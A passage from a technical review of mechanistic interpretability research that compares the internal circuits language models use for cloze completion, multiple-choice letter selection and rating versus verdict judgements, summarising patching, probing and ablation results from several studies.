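"The capital of France is" and "- Capital of France:" are both cloze prompts with "Paris" as the expected next token, but the model may process them differently.

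In *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished? Enter Query Localization!*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) found many facts for which differently worded queries led to different MLP neurons. Earlier studies had assumed that each fact is associated with a small set of these neurons, called knowledge neurons, regardless of how the query is worded. Chen and colleagues proposed that the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select them. If so, a localization study that uses one wording per fact finds neurons for that wording.

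Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, controlled what the model had learned. They invented 2,000 countries with capitals, so that no fact could come from earlier training, and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, one copy saw 1,000 of the facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and a command. In the second, both copies were trained identically on the other 1,000 facts, all as statements.

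The table shows how often each copy then produced the right capital for 300 of the second-stage facts, averaged over eight training runs. Neither copy was trained on any of these request forms except the one in the first row.

| Request | Trained on statements only | Trained on five forms first |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
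| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The first row shows that both copies had learned the facts equally well. But the statement-only copy couldn't retrieve them through a list item that ended in a colon, and its score stayed at zero even with four times as much training in the second stage. Changing the colon to "is" ("- Capital of X is") raised the score to 94.8%. The ability to use a request form also carried over between topics. When the first stage used currencies, some of them in a form that ended in a colon, the copy later scored 90.0% on the list request for capitals.

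Jang and colleagues then patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which they call the context state. In the statement-only copy, they replaced the context state of the list request with the one from "The capital of X is" for the same country. At layer 4, this raised accuracy on the list request from 0.0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement, from the list request into the statement, cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Patching the country's last token instead left accuracy on the list request at 0.0% in every layer they tried.

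This is consistent with the importance of the subject token in Meng and colleagues' work. They corrupted the subject itself, whereas the two prompts here name the same country and differ only in the form of the request. The two results could both be explained if the model loads the facts about the country at its name in both prompts and goes wrong later, when the last position should extract the capital. Jang and colleagues didn't trace individual heads or MLP layers, so this remains an interpretation.

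At the input, the patch only replaces a colon with "is". To test whether the same is true at later layers, Jang and colleagues also patched in the context state from "The weather today is", which has the right last word but no country. It restored 73.4% at layer 4 but only 1.8% at layer 6. At layer 6, a state from "The currency of X is" still restored 75.7%, almost as much as the state from the matching capital prompt (77.9%). The important information is therefore mostly the last word at first, but by layer 6 it depends on the rest of the prompt. It still doesn't determine which property the model retrieves, because the model named the capital even after receiving a state from a prompt about currency.

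A single direction accounted for much of the effect. The researchers computed it by subtracting the context state of "The value of X:" from that of "The value of X is", so that it contained nothing about capitals. Adding this direction to the failing list request raised accuracy to 92.1%.

The context state also mattered during learning. In another run of the second stage, Jang and colleagues used the same training sentences but shifted the context state towards those of other request forms. Although these forms did not include "The capital of X:", the model afterwards answered 94.3% of requests in that form without any intervention, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random shifts of the same size.

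How far this applies to other models is less certain. After statement-only training, the list request scored 4.0% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.8% in Llama-3.2-1B, but 60.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen, the reverse replacement reduced the statement score from 99.9% to only 55.0%, so other parts of the model must also have supported retrieval. All four models are small, and the facts were artificial. Large models have been trained on requests in many forms and may behave more like the copy trained on five forms, in which the context states of the list request and the statement stayed much more similar through the later layers.

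Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, provide some evidence on ordinary facts in 16 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question and of versions with a different wording, format, context or language. After removing the shift that all facts had in common, they scored how stable the activation was. A score of 1 means the activation didn't move any further, and 0.5 means it moved as far as the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on factual questions, so the remaining movement was usually large.

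A given model was also more likely to answer an altered question correctly when its activations for the fact were stable. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in their original form, it got 83.8% of the altered versions right for stable facts and 66.3% for unstable ones. This is only a correlation, and because the stability score combines all four kinds of change, it doesn't isolate the effect of format.

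### One fact answered with a name, an adjective or a code

The form of the answer can also vary. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models prompts that listed two countries, such as Kenya and China, and asked for the continent of one of them, here the first. Depending on the format, the right answer was "Africa", "African" or an arbitrary code such as "dax". In the code format, the prompt gave the codes (Africa = dax, Asia = wug and Europe = blicket) but not the continent Kenya is in. These prompts are chat questions rather than unfinished sentences, but the model still has to recall the continent, and only the code format shows it a list of possible answers.

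Wei and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, rather than for individual heads or MLP layers. For every layer and format, they averaged the activations for African, Asian and European answers. The differences between these averages define a plane that represents the continent, which they call content. They also found a request direction, which represents which country the question is about, by subtracting the average activation for "second country" requests from the average for "first country" requests and removing its overlap with the content plane.

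They then deleted either the content or the request direction in one layer and measured how much this reduced the right answer's lead over the other country's continent. The table lists the layers where, in all three sets of test questions, this reduced the lead more than any of eight random deletions of the same size did.

| Model (layers) | Answer | Request direction matters in layers | Content matters in layers |
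|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B (36) | Name | 27–29, 31 | 27–36 |
| | Adjective | 30–31 | 27–36 |
| | Code | 27–33 | 27–36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | Name | 15, 21, 24 | 14–28 |
| | Adjective | 14–18, 20–21, 24 | 13–28 |
| | Code | 11–12, 14–26 | 14–28 |
| Gemma-3-4B (34) | Name | 17, 19–24 | 18–34 |
| | Adjective | 20–24 | 18–34 |
| | Code | 24–26 | 17–34 |

The layers where content matters shift by at most one between formats, but the layers for the request direction change much more. In Llama, for example, they go from three scattered layers for names to almost every layer from 11 to 26 for codes. Each test set had only six questions, and Gemma failed one of the code questions even without any intervention, so its code results are less reliable.

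The layers for the request direction also depend on how one constructs it. The table uses one direction for all pairs of countries. In layers 32–36 of Qwen, deleting this shared direction did less damage than random deletions, but when Wei and colleagues constructed a separate direction for each pair, deleting it did clear damage. Deleting the separate directions also removed about five times as much of the activation, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the variation in the request column could therefore come from the measurement.

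Wei and colleagues fitted a new plane for each format, so finding that content matters in the same layers doesn't show that it is the same content. To test whether it is, they measured the change from Africa to Asia on name questions and added it to questions in the other formats. In all three models, this moved the answer from "African" towards "Asian". But it rarely worked for codes. Of the sets of codes that a model could use correctly, the transfer succeeded for one of five in Qwen, none of four in Llama and none of two in Gemma.

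This result may mean that names and adjectives share a representation of the continent that the code format doesn't use, but it may also reflect how similar the words are. The researchers made the change very late, in layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, 33 of 34 in Gemma and the last layer in Llama. By then the model may already have turned the continent into the word it is about to produce. "Asia" and "Asian" are similar words, so making one more likely probably makes the other more likely too, while the code "wug" resembles neither. A transfer in an earlier layer, before the model looks up the code, would better test whether the formats share the recalled fact.

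### Steps that completion does not require

Of these tasks, the code format is the closest to a multiple-choice prompt, because the model has to recall a continent and then find the arbitrary word that stands for it. An ordinary cloze prompt requires no such lookup, and a circuit found with it cannot show how the model compares options or produces a label, as the invented selector and binder illustrated. It also cannot show how a model checks a sum it has been given or uses steps it has written itself.

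A cloze circuit allows some predictions about the multiple-choice format. Because attention cannot reach later positions, two prompts that begin with the same question have identical activations throughout that question, even if only one lists options afterward. Any enrichment of "France" in "What is the capital of France?" therefore happens whether or not options follow. Whether later heads use that enrichment to choose a letter remains an open question.

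Arithmetic is less straightforward, because the model has to produce "C" rather than 38 at the last token of the multiple-choice prompt. If it adds the numbers at that token, only a few layers remain to convert the sum into a letter. If it adds them at an earlier token, it does so where the cloze circuit has no important MLP layers, even if it still adds in the same way.

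## Components found when the model picks a letter

In the prompt "What is the sum of 13 and 25? A. 36 B. 41 C. 38 D. 35 Answer:", the model has to identify 38 as the right answer and then output "C". It can do part of this before the last token, but each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The activation at the label "C" therefore can't indicate that option C is right, because 38 comes after it. That information can appear only from "38" onwards, including at the line break after it and at all later tokens.

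### Symbol binding can fail on its own

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. The 70B model got 68% right when they scored the letters and 65% when they scored the answer texts. The 7B model got 26% with letters, about chance, and 32% with texts, so it seems able to pick out some correct answers that it couldn't link to a letter.

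The models also had to pick the option that matches a given word, which requires no knowledge. Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose it, and they spread their probability evenly over the four letters.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports the same ability emerging during training. Its colour task states the answer in the prompt ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?") and lists four colours, so the model only has to find the letter for "yellow". The accuracy of Olmo 7B, an open model by the Allen Institute for AI, rose from near chance to near 100% on this task between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of about 652,000 training steps. At that point the model still did poorly on harder multiple-choice questions.

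Colour questions therefore test symbol binding alone, while exam questions also test recall. The studies below use both kinds of question and examine different positions in the prompt.

### A mark after each option

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for signs that a model evaluates each option while reading it. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 2,365 questions from the easier part of ARC and 100 colour questions. The colour questions used the wording "this object is white" without naming the object, so the models could not rely on what they knew about things like bananas or corn. Every prompt ended in "Answer: (", so the next token was the answer letter.

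Wong and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probe did poorly in the early layers and well from the middle layers on. In the colour questions, the right word occurs earlier in the prompt, so a probe trained on them might only detect the repetition. The researchers therefore trained the probe on ARC and applied it to the colour questions without retraining. It picked the right option every time in layers 12–27 of Llama and 20–35 of Qwen.

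Activations at the option labels also carried some information about the answer. In the middle layers, the activations at "C" differed depending on whether option B was correct, which is the most a label can reveal about the answer.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers also patched it. They changed the activation only along the probe's direction w and left the rest alone:

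$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{counterfactual}} + (s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{counterfactual}})\,w$$

Here s is the activation's value along w, a kind of correctness score. If s is 3 for an option in the clean run and −1 in the counterfactual run, the patch adds 4w.

A clean prompt might list the options "(A) white (B) grey", followed by two other colours, with white as the right answer. One counterfactual prompt moves the symbols, giving "(B) white (A) grey", and the other moves the contents, giving "(A) grey (B) white". Both change the right answer from "A" to "B". The experimenter then has to decide which clean option to copy from for each counterfactual option. Content-aligned patching copies from white to white and grey to grey, while symbol-aligned patching copies from A to A and B to B.

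The table gives the faithfulness of each patch, which is how far the patch restored the logit of the clean answer. The patches in the last two rows replaced the whole activation instead of one direction.

| Patch | Llama, moved symbols | Llama, moved contents | Qwen, moved symbols | Qwen, moved contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, content-aligned | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
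| Probe direction, symbol-aligned | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| Whole activation, content-aligned | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Whole activation, symbol-aligned | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction is tied more to the symbol than to the content. This fits poorly with their main claim that models first choose among the contents and only later find the symbol.

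The tension disappears on a simpler reading, in which patching moves only a correctness score for each option and no information about letters. White is the right answer in both prompts, so its score should be high in both runs. Content-aligned patching then replaces one high score with another, so the values in the first row should be near 0. Symbol-aligned patching gives white's high score to grey and grey's low score to white. The model should then treat grey as the right answer, and because grey has the label "A" in both counterfactual prompts, the values in the second row should be clearly positive. The table shows this pattern, apart from the −0.281.

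The whole-activation results are harder to reconcile with a strict separation of content and symbol. When the symbols move, white stays in first place and content-aligned patching copies an activation from white to white, so only the label differs. The patch still restored "A" completely in Llama (1.02), although the label in front of white was "B". The activation after an option must therefore contain information about its label, either the letter or an identifier that later components use to find the letter.

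The researchers suspect that Llama's result was only 0.178 because the copied activation clashes with the surrounding text, since it describes white but follows the word "grey". But this doesn't fully explain the result, because the symbol-aligned patch on moved symbols involves the same clash and reached 0.937. The metric also tracks the logit of one letter rather than the difference between two, so a patch that raised the logits of all four letters would count as a recovery.

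### Place first, letter later

Wong and colleagues used a second probe to test whether the model has settled on a winner once it has read all the options. They used it to predict which of the four options was the winner from the activations at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (". The probe could identify the winner at the line break in the middle layers, and at the answer tokens only in later layers, where it was very accurate.

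On ordinary prompts, the first option is always labeled A, so the probe could be detecting either the correct option's position or its letter. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the labels without moving the contents or retraining the probe. If the labels ran C, A, D, B and the first option was correct, the probe at the line break could still identify the position (first) but not the letter (C). Near the end of the prompt, it could identify the letter with near-perfect accuracy but not the position.

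This is good evidence that the probe's signal changes from place to letter, but weaker evidence that the letter is absent earlier. Place and letter always coincided in training, so the probe could fit the data by learning only one of them, and the whole-activation patches suggest that some information about the label is already present.

The patching results differed more by position. Copying the part of the activation that the winner probe reads had a large effect at the final "(", where it overshot the clean run in some layers, but almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at "Answer".

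When the symbols move, the lack of an early effect is weak evidence, because the winner's place is the same in both runs and restoring it changes nothing. The same was true of the invented selector when only the labels were swapped. When the contents move, the winner goes from first place to second. Restoring first place did not bring back "A", as it should have if later components relied on the winner's place.

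The probe may read too few directions to capture what the model uses, or the model may never store a winner for later use, and the last token instead attends to the marks after each option. The second possibility fits the first experiment, in which patching those marks did change the answer. Wong and colleagues favour an early choice followed by late binding. Their causal evidence supports late binding, but the evidence for an early choice comes mainly from the probe. They also note that they tested two fairly small models with one prompt template and didn't examine individual attention heads.

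The experiments by Mueller and colleagues provide causal evidence for the step from place to letter. As described earlier, they could control the place and the letter separately on ARC questions by copying learned directions from one prompt to another. The same held for colour questions. In the best layer, the prediction based on the place was right 93% of the time for Gemma-2 2B, 91% for Llama-3.1 8B and 100% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The figures for the prediction based on the letter were 97%, 100% and 95%, in the same order.

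In Gemma, the right option's position in the list could be isolated in the middle layers at that option's label, and then at the last token. The label comes before the option's content, so it can't encode whether the option is right. It probably encodes something like "third item", which the option's later tokens copy and pass on if the model picks that option.

The colour data had only about 100 examples. The letter's higher scores may partly reflect that the researchers allowed it half the dimensions of the residual stream but allowed the place only 16. Their method also learns its directions from the hypothesis it is testing. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) repeated the test with a method that describes the activations without using the hypothesis and only then selects the parts that match the place. This method scored up to 15 points higher than sparse autoencoders, so the place doesn't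 seem to be an artefact of one supervised method.

### From the right option to its letter

Lieberum and colleagues looked for the components of Chinchilla 70B that directly raise the logit of the correct letter. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logits, excluding its influence on later components. They scored each component by its direct effect on the correct letter's logit minus its average direct effect on the logits of all four letters. If C is correct, a head that adds 2 to its logit and nothing to the others scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Like a logit difference, this measure excludes components that raise all four logits equally. The researchers found several such components in early experiments but did not pursue them.

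Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on six MMLU topics. Patching activations into all 45 components from a prompt with a different correct answer shifted most of the model's performance to that answer.

The heads fell into rough groups by what they attend to from the last token. Correct-letter heads attend to the label of the right option and copy it into the output. Other heads attend about equally to all four labels, or always to the same label regardless of the answer. Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen what is already there. Most of the 13 MLP layers helped mainly with one or two letters.

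#### How a correct-letter head finds its label

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position and attends most where the two match. The query here comes from the last token and the keys come from the labels. Lieberum and colleagues split each vector into its average over many prompts, written here with a bar, and the deviation from that average (Δ). The match between query and key is then the sum of three terms:

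$$q \cdot k = q \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot \Delta k + \Delta q \cdot \Delta k$$

The first term is the same for all four labels, so it cannot favour one of them. The second term could favour the right label if that label's key contained a mark meaning "correct", because the same query would then match it in every prompt. In the data, only the last term identified the right label, so the query must change with the answer. When the third label is right, for example, the query in effect selects the third label rather than the label marked as correct.

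The deviations of queries and keys could be reduced from 128 dimensions to three without loss of performance. The keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each letter pointed towards the corresponding corner. Three dimensions are always enough for four averages that sum to zero, because any three of the averages determine the fourth. The more informative results are that queries and keys use the same three dimensions and that the heads choose between the labels just as well without the others.

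A simple token position ("attend to token 110") can't explain the match, because the researchers patched between questions of different lengths.

#### What supplies the query and the letter

To find what determines which label the correct-letter heads attend to, Lieberum and colleagues patched only the connections that lead into these heads' queries. One head in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, which also includes its effects through later components. This head and two similar ones, which the researchers call content gatherers, attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's content.

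The letter itself comes from many MLP layers, mostly after layer 15. At the label tokens, these layers gradually add information about which letter it is, in the same way whether or not the option is right. Each correct-letter head reads a somewhat different part of that information.

For the option "C. 38", the MLP layers would prepare the label "C" for copying before the model processes 38. A content gatherer would later bring information about the third option to the last token, and a correct-letter head would use it to find "C" and raise its logit. The researchers tested some of these links and only hypothesized others. They don't know how the content gatherers recognize the right content. One guess is that the query contains a compressed version of the question, which the heads match against each option's content.

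The account has other gaps. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. When "B" was the right answer, almost all 45 components had negative total effects, and the researchers could not explain why.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes similar "decision heads", which attend mostly to the contents of the options and less to the labels. It compares them to content gatherers, so this type of head is probably not unique to Chinchilla.

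#### The last token, layer by layer

Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU, the colour task and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Their main results use prompts with three solved examples, but they also tested prompts with none. They ran the same question twice, with the right answer in a different position each time, then copied the activation at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time.

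In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying activations changed the predicted letter only when they came from layer 24 or later, although layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag. Patching attention and MLP outputs separately showed that the effect came from attention, and at layer 24 from a single head.

Converting the activations at each layer into logits, as if the model ended there, showed when the letter became visible. The letter's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29, a little after the decisive layer. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 attention heads contributed noticeably to any letter. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the right letter and the others, while the MLP layers raised the logits of all the letters together.

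The important layers were largely the same for all three datasets, including MMLU, where Olmo made many more mistakes than on colours. But they differed between models and changed with the number of solved examples. The layers in Chinchilla don't match Olmo's either. Chinchilla's strongest correct-letter head is in layer 40 of 80, whereas Olmo makes the corresponding step in the last quarter of its layers.

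The single head in layer 24 of Olmo could be a content gatherer and the later heads correct-letter heads, but the experiments measured the heads' outputs and not what the heads attend to, so they don't show this. Another experiment fits the idea. When the researchers copied activations between a prompt with the labels A to D and one with the labels 1 to 4, keeping the right option in the same position, the decisive layer was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 supplies the right option's position and layer 29 supplies the symbol at that position, which matches the two steps that Mueller and colleagues identified in other models.

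### Labels other than A to D

Lieberum and colleagues changed the labels and patched the attention of correct-letter heads again to test whether these heads depend only on an item's position in the list. If they did, it wouldn't matter whether the third item was labelled C, B or 3.

With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter, so the match was weaker. Neither replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons nor removing the introductory sentence made a significant difference. The heads therefore seem to combine a general representation of "nth item" with something specific to A, B, C and D.

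When the answers were labeled 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly, and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to help. They barely attended to the numbers. This comparison is less controlled, because the researchers also had to change the punctuation and the end of the prompt to suit how the model splits numbers into tokens.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the labels in the prompt were Q, Z, R and X, the activations of two of their models, Olmo and Qwen, first favoured A, B, C and D. They then switched abruptly to the right symbols, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. The labels O, E, B and P had the same effect. Patching gave consistent results. Activations copied from a Q/Z/R/X prompt into an A/B/C/D prompt made the model favour the new letter only from layer 29 on, compared with layer 24 for ordinary labels.

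The "A" in the middle layers does not necessarily mean that the model was about to answer "A". It more likely reflects some default to letters when the labels are unfamiliar letters. Another possible explanation is that the internal code for "first" resembles the code for "A", since the first item in a list usually has that label. However, "A" should then also have appeared when the labels were 1 to 4, and its probability stayed negligible in that case.

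Models also differ in how far they separate a label from its position in the list. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, the arrangement of the activations at the labels changed considerably in Qwen3-8B but still followed the list order in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen2.5-VL, which also processes images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four heads that consistently attend to the option labels, though how strongly depends on the symbols used. The study measured only attention and did not intervene on these heads.

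Even within the multiple-choice format, then, a study with numbered options could miss heads that a study with lettered options would list.

### Options before the question

The activation after an option can mark that option as correct only if the question comes earlier in the prompt. If the prompt starts with "A. 36 B. 41 C. 38 D. 35" and only then asks for the sum of 13 and 25, the activation after 38 can't indicate that 38 is right. Even when the question comes first, an option's correctness can depend on a later option. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, whether "rock" is correct depends on the option that follows.

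An informal experiment with three Llama 3 models compared putting the question first with putting the options first. It used only combinations of model and task with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, answered 98.6% of easy ARC questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. For each order, the experimenter listed the heads with the largest direct effects on the right letter, stopping once they made up 80% of the total effect.

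The two orders gave nearly identical lists of heads, and the strongest heads ranked the same in both. The lists included heads that attend to the correct option's label, to the line break after it, to the last few tokens, or always to one particular label.

The models also succeeded where marks after the options are impossible, so such marks can't be the only mechanism. The models may still use them in the usual order. Direct effects mostly identify the output stage, which in both versions outputs the letter of an option the model has already identified. The components that identify the option could therefore differ completely between versions without changing the list of components found by direct effects. Restricting the comparison to cases with high accuracy in both orders may also have excluded models that depend on the marks.

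Lieberum and colleagues speculated that content gatherers match the question against the contents from the last token. If so, the gatherers would work whether the question or the options came first. A model could do this and still benefit from the marks when the question comes first. That would agree with Wong and colleagues' patching results and with the 70B model's somewhat lower accuracy when the options came first.

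### Components with no counterpart in a cloze prompt

In "The sum of 13 and 25 is", there is no list to search and no label to copy. Several components found in the multiple-choice format therefore have no equivalent role there:

- the activations that mark an option as right after the model has read it
- content gatherers, which attend to the right option's content
- MLP layers that prepare the labels for copying
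- correct-letter heads and the heads that attend to one label or to all of them
- the late layers that replace a default letter with an unusual label such as "Q"

The same heads and MLP layers are present when the model completes a sentence, but they may do something else there. A correct-letter head finds an earlier token and copies it into the output, as the name movers in GPT-2 Small do with names, so one head could do both jobs in the same model. Lieberum and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice prompts, so they can't say what the heads they found do in ordinary text. If a head appeared in both a cloze circuit and a multiple-choice circuit, circuit overlap would count it as shared even though it copied an answer in one and a label in the other.

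Conversely, a cloze circuit contains parts that the model may also need for a multiple-choice prompt, such as the MLP layers that enrich "France" with facts or those that add two numbers. Their absence from the lists above is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. Colour questions require no recall or arithmetic, so they wouldn't reveal these parts. The patching experiments of Wiegreffe, Mueller, Wong and their colleagues mostly moved options or changed labels and kept the question the same, so a component that computes 38 would score zero. Lieberum and colleagues patched between different questions but selected components by their direct effect on the letters, and there is no reason to expect a component that computes 38 to raise "C" directly.

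## The same item answered in two formats

The cloze and multiple-choice circuits described so far come from separate studies with different tasks, models and methods. A cleaner comparison keeps the item fixed and changes only the answer format. Four recent studies do this or come close, comparing ratings with verdicts, letters with free text, computing a sum with checking one, and the same options under different labels.

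Most of this work bears on the hypothesis that a shared core of components works out the answer in the same way in every format, and a format-specific output stage then converts it into the required token. The two-stage selection of letters fits this hypothesis, but experiments within the multiple-choice format can't show that another format relies on the same core. The hypothesis predicts that an item's circuits in two formats overlap except in the late layers, and that copying the core's activations from one format into the other transfers the answer.

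### Ratings and verdicts on the same text

A model that grades text can give seemingly contradictory judgments when the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues looked for the components behind such inconsistencies in five instruction-tuned models: Gemma-3 (12B and 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) and Llama-3.1-8B.

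The models judged whether a sentence is grammatical (the dataset CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how helpful a chatbot's response is (RewardBench) and how positive a review is (Yelp). Each item appeared in two prompts, one for a rating from 1 to 5 and one for a verdict. The verdict was "Yes" or "No" for most tasks and one of three labels, such as "Entailment", for MNLI.

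Feldhus and colleagues found the circuits with the position-aware attribution patching of Haklay and colleagues. The clean and counterfactual prompts had the same format and length but contained items with opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For ratings, the researchers measured the expected rating, which is the average of the numbers 1 to 5 weighted by their probabilities. They computed these probabilities over the five numbers alone, so a component that only makes the model answer with a number scores zero.

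Rating circuits of at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the judgement in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task. The clearest failures were Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero.

The researchers then compared the rating circuit for each task with the verdict circuit for the same items. They interpret whatever the two circuits share as an evaluator, which judges the text, and whatever only one contains as a formatter, which turns the judgement into a number or a word. For CoLA in Gemma-3-12B, they report that 3 of 17 heads belong to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the verdict circuit. (Their detailed list has 7 verdict-only heads, for a total of 19.) The overlap index for heads is thus below 0.2, although the circuits also share MLP layers.

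The depth of these heads doesn't fit a shared core followed by an output stage. All three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers, where they pass information from the end of the instructions to the final token. Eight of the nine rating heads are in layers 6 to 26. One, in layer 6, only moves information between neighbouring words of the sentence. Another, in layer 16, probably collects grammatical features, which seems closer to evaluating a sentence than to formatting a number.

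The heads that work within the sentence probably behave the same way in both formats. Both CoLA prompts put the sentence before the question, so if they open with the same words, every activation within the sentence is identical and only the gradient in the attribution score can differ. The head in layer 6 would then do the same work for ratings and verdicts, but later components would use its output differently. The head could also have fallen just above the 200-edge cut-off in one format and just below it in the other.

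The roles also depend on the task. Of the 25 heads in the STS-B circuits, ten are mainly shared, but four of those ten serve only ratings on CoLA. The table lists the heads that occur on both tasks, numbered by layer and position within the layer.

| Heads | Role on CoLA | Main role on STS-B |
|---|---|---|
| 45.3, 46.12, 47.7 | Shared | Shared |
| 20.9, 25.12, 26.1, 44.8 | Rating only | Shared |
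| 19.0, 23.3 | Rating only | Rating only |
| 27.9, 43.3, 47.6 | Verdict only | Verdict only |

Five heads keep a format-specific role on both tasks. Only one of them, head 47.6, acts at the final token, where we would expect an output stage to act.

### Differences caused by sampling, wording and method

Feldhus and colleagues also measured how much circuits vary while the answer format stays the same. They randomly divided each task's items into halves and traced a rating circuit on each half. For CoLA in Qwen2.5-7B, the 100 strongest edges of the two circuits had an overlap index of 0.76. In Gemma-3-12B, the index was only 0.35, so the split into 3, 9 and 5 heads may partly reflect the choice of sentences.

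They also reworded the rating prompts for three tasks in these two models. The milder version changes only the instruction, for example by replacing the question "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" with a request to rate the sentence's acceptability from 1 to 5. The stronger version also renames labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". With 200 edges, circuits overlapped with the original by 0.54–0.75 after the milder change and by 0.42–0.56 after the stronger one. Circuits for different judgement tasks overlapped by 0.24–0.49, so the stronger rewording can change a circuit about as much as changing the task.

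This is a problem for comparing the formats, because the rating prompts end in "Rating:" and most verdict prompts end in "Answer:". Part of the difference between the two circuits could come from this difference in wording. The rewordings stayed within the rating format, so they don't show how large that part is.

The search method had an even greater effect on the edges. The researchers repeated the search on ten MNLI pairs with ACDC, a slower method that patches one edge at a time. Its circuits had an edge overlap of 0.02–0.03 with those from attribution patching, but a component overlap of 0.16 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.31 in Gemma-3-12B.

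A layer-by-layer comparison gives better evidence for a format-specific output stage. The researchers compared the STS-B rating circuit with the rating circuits for three other tasks and with the verdict circuit for the same sentence pairs. The overlaps changed similarly through the middle layers. In the final layers, the STS-B rating circuit overlapped least with the verdict circuit, so sharing a format mattered more there than sharing items.

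The model seems to start preparing for the format much earlier, however. The researchers examined the MLP layers of Gemma-3-12B with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate an MLP layer with a large set of features. From layer 25 of 48 on, features that respond to numbers in general were active on all the CoLA rating prompts, whatever rating the model gave. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model prepares to output a number while it is still evaluating the sentence.

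### Removing the components that both formats share

If the shared components specialize in judging text, removing them should impair judgement and leave other abilities mostly intact. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the components that ratings and verdicts share on CoLA, MNLI and STS-B. As a control, they zeroed the outputs of an equal number of random heads and MLP layers.

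The table gives percent accuracy before and after removing the shared components, with the result for random components in brackets. The clinical questions come from MMLU. The claims require a "true" or "false" answer, and the fact completions are cloze prompts.

| Model | Components removed | Clinical questions | Claims | Fact completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP layers | 78 → 48 (20) | 82 → 84 (48) | 45 → 5 (3) |
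| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP layers | 76 → 47 (22) | 79 → 48 (49) | 63 → 6 (12) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP layers | 79 → 18 (56) | 81 → 80 (77) | 60 → 50 (63) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP layers | 88 → 85 (63) | 87 → 81 (75) | 62 → 54 (54) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP layers | 79 → 82 (80) | 83 → 83 (81) | 59 → 46 (62) |

The researchers conclude that the evaluator is a fairly separate system in every model except Gemma-3-12B, because removing it usually did less damage than removing random components. This is weak evidence of separation, since random removal can itself do severe damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing ten random components reduced accuracy on the clinical questions to chance, while removing the ten shared ones still lowered it by 30 percentage points and eliminated nearly all correct fact completions. In both Gemma models, removing the shared components damaged completions more than random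 removal did, so ratings, verdicts and cloze prompts may share some MLP layers.

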